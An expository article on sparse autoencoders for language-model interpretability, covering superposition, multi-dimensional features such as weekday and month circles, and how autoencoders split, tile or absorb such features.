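# Multi-dimensional features in sparse autoencoders and the group-sparse objectives meant to keep them whole

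## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption of one direction per feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity as a sum of a few fixed directions from a long list learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Byzantine Empire. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations. The method grew out of older work on sparse coding, much of it about natural images and the visual cortex. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply it to language models.

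Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grant that they have performed worse than simple baselines such as logistic regression or plain prompting when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or steer, but argue that the method's strength is finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. For that use, a person must be able to look at one unit of the autoencoder and see what it represents, which is harder if one feature of the network is spread over dozens of units.

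### Why a layer may hold more features than neurons

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, the two language models on which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tests a grouped alternative to the standard sparse autoencoder. The entries are loosely called the layer's neurons. Some neurons track one property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

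Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the explanation that most later work starts from. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. In their experiment, a tiny network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

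When feature directions overlap, a reading along one feature's direction also picks up its neighbours. This interference is small when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent at p = 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are, so the nonlinearity in sparse autoencoders matters.

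Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular.

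The other premise is the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-dimensional form it holds that a feature corresponds to a fixed direction φᵢ in activation space, and that a single number αᵢ gives its strength on a given input. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i$$

Projecting the activation onto φᵢ roughly measures the feature, and adding more of φᵢ should shift the network's behaviour accordingly. Elhage and colleagues expected this because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which claims that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, which claims this only for some. They find good support for the weak version and enough counterexamples to treat the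 hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### The standard design

A sparse autoencoder takes both premises and turns them into a training problem. Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The encoder maps it to a code z with m entries, where m is usually several times n, and the decoder maps the code back:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, w_j$$

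ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry zⱼ is a latent, and the vector wⱼ is its decoder direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|, \qquad \|w_j\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The penalty is the L1 norm of the code, and λ sets its weight. The aim is to keep the number of active latents small, but that number does not change when a latent's value changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 norm serves as a substitute. The decoder directions must have unit length because training could otherwise halve every latent and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

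Shi and colleagues use "feature" only for something in the network and call the zⱼ latents, because an investigation has to establish whether a latent matches a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both. In the 2023 experiments, on small open models of the Pythia family, Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents scored higher than neurons or principal components on an automated measure of interpretability. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

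### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

The L1 penalty penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so training shrinks latents even on inputs where the feature is clearly present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, which leaves reconstruction error as the main training loss and lets the researcher set the sparsity directly. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died, meaning that they stopped firing and so stopped learning. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. They used a better initialisation and an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to fit the remaining reconstruction error.

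With a fixed k, the encoder keeps the same number of activations for simple and complicated inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to the whole batch. For a batch of B inputs, the encoder keeps the Bk largest activations, so a single input may use more or fewer than k. After training, the encoder keeps activations above a fixed threshold instead of comparing them across the batch.

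*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries together. In the paper's main language-model experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. This encourages the early latents to stay general and leaves less opportunity for absorption, a fault in which later, specialised latents activate in place of general ones on some inputs.

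Barez and colleagues describe the L1 autoencoder as now mainly a baseline, and Dalili and Mahdavi use TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders as the main comparisons for their grouped design on GPT-2. These variants change how the encoder selects latents or require parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. They all keep the decoder described above, with one direction for each latent.

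### How researchers score an autoencoder

Dictionary width is the number of latents m, which equals the number of decoder directions. Dalili and Mahdavi also count directions for grouped models, so a group of six latents adds six to the width. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, recommends comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores change with sparsity and a comparison at only one value can be misleading.

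Explained variance, also written R², is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here x̄ is the mean activation, so an autoencoder that always returned the mean would score zero. The measure weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much the network uses it.

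The cross-entropy score (CE score, or "loss recovered") tests the effect on the network itself. The experimenter runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measures its next-token prediction loss, H*. With H_orig for the loss on the untouched model and H₀ for the loss when zeros replace the activation, the score is

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

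Suppose the three losses are 3.0 untouched, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. The score is then 7.8/8.0, or 97.5 per cent. Zeros raise the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well, and a difference of one point near the top of the scale matters more than it appears to. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

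Automated interpretability scoring (AutoInterp) uses a second language model as judge. The judge sees text on which a latent fires, writes a short description of the latent, and then uses that description to predict which held-out passages will activate it. In SAEBench, the score is the judge's accuracy on a mix of activating and random passages. Cunningham and colleagues instead used the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths, so their older scores are not comparable with SAEBench's. Descriptions that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "all instances of *stop*" earned a high score under an earlier version of the procedure.

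It is hard to judge an autoencoder by any one of these numbers. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and found that Matryoshka models did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures but were clearly better at separating one concept from another.

### Three latents in a plane

A small example shows what the design assumes. The activation has two entries, and the autoencoder has three latents with unit decoder directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions without biases, and TopK keeps one latent.

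The activation (3, 4) gives the latents the values 3, 4 and 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5. TopK keeps only the 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) with no error and one active latent. The code (3, 4, 0) is also exact, but it uses two latents. An L1 penalty also prefers the single latent, because the two codes have L1 norms of 5 and 7. Unlike TopK, however, the L1 penalty shrinks the latent's value. With λ = 0.1, the best value for the third latent is 4.95, because raising it to 5 would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

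If the activation turns by about 16 degrees, to (4, 3), the latents take the values 4, 3 and 4.8. TopK again keeps the third, and the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.96, about 8 per cent of the activation's squared length of 25. The autoencoder can remove the error by using two latents, for instance with the code (1.75, 0, 3.75), or by learning a fourth latent that points along (0.8, 0.6). A single latent can only move the reconstruction along its own line, which is enough for a feature that varies only in strength.

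In most designs a latent covers only half of that line because its activation cannot be negative, so covering the other half takes another latent. For example, the activation vector (−3, −4) gives the values −3, −4 and −5, ReLU sets all three to zero, and the reconstruction is the origin.

The code (1.75, 0, 3.75) has an L0 of two, as though the input contained two separate things. It may, but (3, 4) and (4, 3) might equally be two values of one feature, which the network stores as a point in the plane. Some language models appear to store the days of the week this way, around a circle, and one number along one direction cannot identify the day. The training loss has no term that treats w₁ and w₃ as belonging together.

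Good reconstruction does not show how an autoencoder represents a multi-dimensional feature. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but would reveal no structure. A real autoencoder has a finite width and is limited to perhaps a hundred active latents. When a feature needs two or more coordinates, does such an autoencoder represent it with a few latents that together serve as its axes, or with many latents that each cover a small piece of it? If it splits the feature among many latents, can a different rule for counting sparsity keep the feature whole?

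## What makes a feature multi-dimensional

Two numbers that locate a point in a plane may belong to separate features. A language model could store a town's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, and a researcher could treat them as two one-dimensional features without losing anything. But when a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, neither coordinate means much without the other. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) turns this intuition into a definition.

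### Reducible and irreducible features

In their definition, a feature is a function f that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset, and the definition considers only those inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and some shift c split its vectors into two shorter vectors, a and b,

$$R f + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

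such that their joint distribution p(a, b) meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two parts are statistically independent, so knowing a gives no information about b.
- It is a mixture, meaning that p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b) for some w between 0 and 1. On a share w of the inputs b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs occupy a region that does not overlap with these. This condition is meant for parts that do not occur together.

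If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index, S(f) = min I(a; b), is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes the two parts independent. For points in a plane, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each from a 40-by-40 grid of bins.

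The ε-mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fits into one thin strip:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here v sets the direction of the strip, c sets its position, and ε is 0.1. Two features that lie along perpendicular lines and are never active together score at least 50 per cent, because a strip along the line with more points contains at least half of them. Points spread evenly around a circle score about 22 per cent, and the best strip lies along the circle's edge. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

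### The circle, its plane and the cone

A circle can have one, two or three dimensions, depending on what we count. The curve itself has one dimension, since a single angle identifies any point on it. The smallest flat space that contains it has two, since no straight line contains a circle.

A further dimension can appear when the feature varies in strength. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from the company that develops the Claude models, argues that strength should act as scaling. Each point on the curve then traces a ray from the origin, and the whole curve contracts to zero as the feature fades. If the circle is centred on the origin, the rays fill its plane and the subspace still has two dimensions. If it is not, they can form a cone:

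$$f = s\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ h)$$

The angle θ gives the day, s gives the strength and h is a fixed offset. The two numbers θ and s identify a point on the cone, but the cone spans a three-dimensional linear subspace.

Engels and colleagues found roughly this shape in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of the points, while the first component tracked intensity. For an autoencoder, GPT-2's weekday feature is therefore closer to three-dimensional than two-dimensional. The decoder bias cannot supply the offset, because the decoder adds the bias for every input, while the offset is present only when the feature is active.

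### The definition on four cases

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. They occur together on every place name, but they are roughly independent, so a suitable rotation splits them. But the rotation has to keep right angles, so if a network stored two independent quantities along directions 60 degrees apart, the definition would usually count them as one irreducible feature.

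Suppose instead that each day of the week had its own direction in a seven-dimensional space, perpendicular to the others. If all days were equally common, a flat slice through the points for six of them would contain 86 per cent of the inputs, so the feature would be a mixture. Splitting off one day at a time would leave seven one-dimensional features.

A continuous circle is irreducible, because knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, however the plane is rotated. The seven weekdays, placed on a circle, are the corners of a heptagon. Taken literally, the formula makes these seven exact points a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs. Their mixture index is about 29 per cent, not far above the 22 per cent for a full circle. The tests are therefore poor at distinguishing seven states from a continuous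 ring, and Engels and colleagues do not require a feature to be continuous.

Whether a feature can be split into lower-dimensional features can depend on how the network arranges the concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle and lightness also varies. The surface is two-dimensional but spans three dimensions. If the hue circle were the same size at every lightness, and hue and lightness were independent in the data, the feature would split into a two-dimensional hue feature and a one-dimensional lightness feature. On a bowl with lightness along its axis, the feature can't be split this way because the size of the circle depends on lightness.

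### Evidence from calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders and plotting what each cluster reconstructs by itself. Days of the week and months each appeared in order around a circle in both GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and years of the twentieth century did so in GPT-2 Small. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters ranked by a combination of the two indices, those for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check that the tests give sensible results. They were unsure why they had found so few other interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them.

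A circle in a plot may play no part in what the network computes. To check, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the activation at the day or month token. They fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a unit circle, with the days or months spaced equally around it. Then they moved the point on that circle to a different day, say from Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the circle encodes the day, the model should now answer as though the prompt had named Thursday.

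In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with the one from a prompt containing the other day, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. In Mistral, the researchers also moved the point to other radii and angles, and concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day.

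The plane they found through the autoencoder also worked. They measured the effect as the original answer's logit (the network's raw score for a token) minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, and a circle fitted directly to the task gave −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane gave −2.32, while the circle had almost no effect (0.03).

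These interventions show that the circle carries the input day, but not that the network adds days by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 around layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

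The addition itself relies on multi-dimensional features, though not on the calendar circles. Feucht and colleagues found that the model stores the sum as pairs of sine and cosine coordinates with periods such as 5 and 10, and each pair also forms a circle. Changing these coordinates changed the answers for months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to amplify the coordinates tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation also matter.

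### The sum-of-subspaces model

If some features need several dimensions, the weighted sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis becomes a sum of vectors from small subspaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} V_i f_i + \eta$$

S is the small set of features active on the input. The vector fᵢ holds the dᵢ coordinates of feature i, the columns of Vᵢ span its subspace, and η is noise. When every dᵢ is one, this reduces to the earlier model. Engels and colleagues propose the same sum, without the noise term, as the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. They require the subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that |u · v| ≤ δ for some small δ and any unit vectors u and v from different subspaces.

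Any vector in a subspace is a sum of vectors along the subspace's axes, so we can also describe any activation that fits the multi-dimensional model using single directions. The multi-dimensional model adds a claim about which directions belong together. If that claim is correct, splitting a feature along arbitrary axes produces parts that depend on one another, whereas different features should be independent.

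Features that take up more dimensions leave less room for others. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the activation vector, but the exponent they can guarantee shrinks with the square of the largest subspace dimension. If that guarantee is close to the true limit, training would strongly favor storing each feature in as few dimensions as possible. It may not be close, because their upper bound is much higher.

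Under the equation, a feature can trace any shape inside its subspace. Bhalla and colleagues study a narrower version in which each contribution lies on a smooth curve or surface. They present it as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. Engels and colleagues likewise call their evidence preliminary.

### Many discrete features or one continuous feature

The main objection to multi-dimensional features is that a list of one-dimensional features can fit the same data. In the toy model of superposition, five unrelated features shared a plane as the corners of a pentagon but were still five separate features. Seven weekdays in a plane could likewise be seven separate features. Their calendar order does not rule this out, because correlations in the training data can also arrange separate features in a circle. Olah's note similarly describes a continuous feature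 as an infinite collection of one-dimensional ones, because each point on its curve defines a ray with a fixed meaning.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out both readings for one behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicting where lines end in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and looked for the character count in the early layers.

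"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" studies how a language model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. It identifies ten relevant latents in a dictionary of 10 million, trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a crosscoder. Each latent responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance. The feature is therefore one-dimensional as a curve, but its subspace has about six dimensions. The ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions. Substituting a different count within the six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke the line.

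The extra dimensions matter for comparing the character count with the line width, even though a linear probe could predict the count from the activation with an R² of 0.985. An attention head, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, uses an inner product to select which earlier token to read. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the inner product peak when the line is almost full. If each quantity were a single number, the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

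In the discrete reading, the same mechanism is a table of interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid and call the extra length of the discrete one a "complexity tax". They also say they probably would not have found the curve without the latents, because their early attempts with probes failed.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges of counts, which supports the discrete reading of the data. If the ten latents were an arbitrary way to cut up the curve, a larger dictionary should cut it more finely. The match was imperfect, since some latents covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly to different line widths.

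I think the strongest evidence for a continuous feature would be natural inputs that fall between the known values and affect behaviour accordingly.

The character count comes close to this. Every count occurs in ordinary text, and probes trained to recover the exact number are off by about five characters on average, so neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart.

For weekdays, Olah's note suggests asking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in layer 30 of Mistral. "Very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues added evidence from steering, which means changing an activation to influence the output. They fitted a smooth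 closed curve through the seven weekday averages at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order, whereas moving in a straight line between two days made it jump between non-neighbouring days. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. They found the same pattern for months, letters and ages.

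Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested both findings and favour seven discrete states. Clock times moved the weekday activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size to the clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large step outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

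The smooth steering depended on the layer. At layer 28, close to the output, a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, behaviour barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. With uncertain prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre, rather than into the gaps between days, as the odds became more equal. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had removed the shift that context causes in all seven days alike.

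For weekdays, this is better evidence than the earlier results because it directly tests the space between the days. But part of the step pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, and the study covers only one concept, which has just seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

The seven days of the week are discrete states, but they can still share a two-dimensional subspace. If their directions are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of about 0.62. The sum-of-subspaces model requires separate features to be nearly orthogonal, so it has to place the days in one subspace. But if the network uses only those seven points, an autoencoder with one latent per day has not necessarily split anything. The case for keeping a feature whole is stronger when the network uses the entire curve, as it does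 for the character count.

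## What an ordinary sparse autoencoder does to a subspace feature

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circular feature in several ways, and the reconstruction error may be similar for all of them. To compare them, suppose a network's feature subspace is a plane, where it places the twelve months evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and April at 90. Dates within a month fall in between, so the feature uses the whole circle.

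### Capture, tiling and absorption on a circle of months

Bhalla and colleagues define capture for any curve or surface that a feature traces, which they call a manifold. An autoencoder captures the feature at precision ε if there is one fixed set of latents S*, no larger than the dimension of the feature subspace, such that

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{j \in S^*} z_j(x)\, w_j \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ of the feature}$$

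For the months, S* could be two latents whose decoder directions point towards January and April. March, at 60 degrees, gives them the values 0.5 and 0.87. But July would need a value of −1 on the January latent, and a ReLU latent can't be negative. The autoencoder therefore needs two more latents, pointing towards July and October, and the total of four exceeds the limit in the definition. The problem disappears if the circle is offset from the origin, as it is for GPT-2's weekday feature. The subspace then has three dimensions, and three latents can reconstruct every point with positive values if their decoder directions point to the corners of a triangle that encloses the circle.

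Feature splitting means representing one feature with several latents. The term originally described one latent becoming several when researchers train a larger autoencoder. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case. They consider this mostly harmless, because a person can easily recognise both parts. A single "month" latent that becomes twelve in a larger autoencoder is a similar case.

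When each of those latents responds to one region of the circle, the splitting is tiling. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms:

- In shattering, the regions barely overlap. Twelve latents each cover one month, and only the March latent fires on a date in March. Moving around the circle passes the activity from one latent to the next. The reconstruction is exact at the centre of each region, but at the border between two months, 15 degrees away, a single latent misses by 26 per cent of the radius.
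- In dilution, the regions overlap heavily. A date in March might activate eight latents, April might activate six of those and two others, and September might activate none of them. No small fixed set accounts for the whole circle.

The representation of months in a real model seems more diluted, with activation spread across many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names in an autoencoder for Mistral-7B. The twelve dominant latents contributed only 28 per cent of the total activation of the 77.

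Absorption has a different cause. Suppose one latent fires for every month and another fires only for May. Both should fire on May, but the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by adding the general "month" direction to the May latent's decoder direction and leaving the general latent inactive on May. The reconstruction stays exact, but anyone who uses the general latent to find months will miss May.

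Chanin and colleagues found such a gap in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but on "short" it did not fire, and a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. After they removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

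They also produced absorption in a toy dataset with four perpendicular, one-dimensional features. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. Absorption therefore does not require a multi-dimensional feature, and an autoencoder that kept every circle whole could still have it.

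### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from four conditions. The feature lies in a k-dimensional subspace (after the autoencoder's bias has absorbed any offset), some set of k decoder directions spans exactly that subspace, the reconstruction error is at most λ, and the dictionary is sufficiently incoherent:

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions. For the plane of months, k is 2 and the limit on μ is 1/3, so every pair of decoder directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For a six-dimensional subspace, the limit is 1/11, which raises the minimum angle to about 85 degrees. If the conditions hold, an idealised decoder captures the feature with an error proportional to λ.

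These conditions exclude most practical failures. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their neighbours, so a tiled dictionary never qualifies. Neither does the four-latent solution for the months, because January and July point in opposite directions and their absolute cosine similarity is 1. Engels and colleagues found roughly 2,700 clusters of latents linked by cosine similarities of at least 0.5 in their Mistral autoencoder, so that dictionary fails the condition even for a plane. The theorem also assumes, without justification, that training has already produced the right k directions.

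An encoder may use even a suitable dictionary poorly. The proof relies on orthogonal matching pursuit, which takes the trained dictionary and computes the code step by step. At each step it selects the decoder direction that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, then refits the coefficients. A trained encoder instead computes all latents at once, with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, and cannot revise them. Bhalla and colleagues call this difference the amortization gap. The theorem shows that capture is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained autoencoder achieves it.

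### Capture in a synthetic benchmark

Bhalla and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew every feature. It contains 48 features, six variants each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. The researchers scaled the features to equal size and placed each in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every input is the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, plus a small amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these inputs, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

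Capture is the R² with which a few latents reconstruct one feature's true contribution. These are the latents whose decoder directions best explain that contribution, and there are at most about as many of them as the feature's subspace has dimensions. They keep the values the encoder gave them, and all other latents are set to zero. A score near 1 means that a small fixed set of latents reconstructs the feature.

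The scores peaked near k = 4. At lower k, latents served several unrelated features at once. Bhalla and colleagues call this regime shattering, although it does not quite match their definition, in which each latent covers its own region of one feature. At higher k, many redundant latents fired on each input and the features became diluted.

Even the best-scoring autoencoder probably doesn't capture the shapes completely. The eight kinds of shape span 2.6 dimensions on average, so an input made from four of them needs about ten coordinates, and an autoencoder with k = 4 can supply only four. Still, the pattern shows that the number of active latents affects how a feature is split, and that a larger k can make the splitting worse. This complicates training on a language model, where the number of active features is unknown and varies between inputs.

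The benchmark is also easier than a language model in that its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they can all fit in the 128-dimensional space without superposition.

### Capture in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. (JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.) They tested nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years, and again measured how well a limited number of latents reconstructs each one. Reconstruction improved as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the concept's subspace. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute these features.

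This result is an average over concepts and designs, so it does not show which design comes closest to capturing a feature. It may also overstate the problem, because nobody knows a feature's true contribution in a real model. The activations come from prompts that vary mainly, but not only, in one concept. For example, the prompts for days also vary the time of day, which Gupta and colleagues found almost entirely outside the weekday circle, so some of the extra latents may represent the time of day.

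The responses of individual latents support the conclusion more directly. For days of the week, different latents responded most strongly in different parts of the subspace. For years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the final digit, firing on every tenth year. I would not count the years as a clear case of splitting, because the decade and the final digit are nearly independent and could be separate features.

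Dalili and Mahdavi measured redundancy differently. They grouped similar decoder directions in published autoencoders and compared the number of latents in each group with the number of principal components needed to explain 80 per cent of the group's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, far below the tenfold excess that Bhalla and colleagues say dilution often produces. However, clustering by direction can miss latents that belong to the same feature.

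### How tiling could crowd out rarer features

Latents that cover one feature are unavailable for others. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked when this would matter. They first trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each covered a smaller arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly. The autoencoder could use dozens of latents on the circle before the loss levelled off.

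They then treated training as a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the loss on that feature, including the sparsity penalty, when nᵢ latents represent it. An optimal autoencoder with N latents solves

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\ \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The model assumes that each latent belongs to one feature and that the feature subspaces are perpendicular. If every feature is a simple direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and the autoencoder learns the N most common features. But each extra latent assigned to a circle, even the hundredth, still reduces the loss a little. If the circle is common enough, that reduction can be larger than the one from learning a rare new feature.

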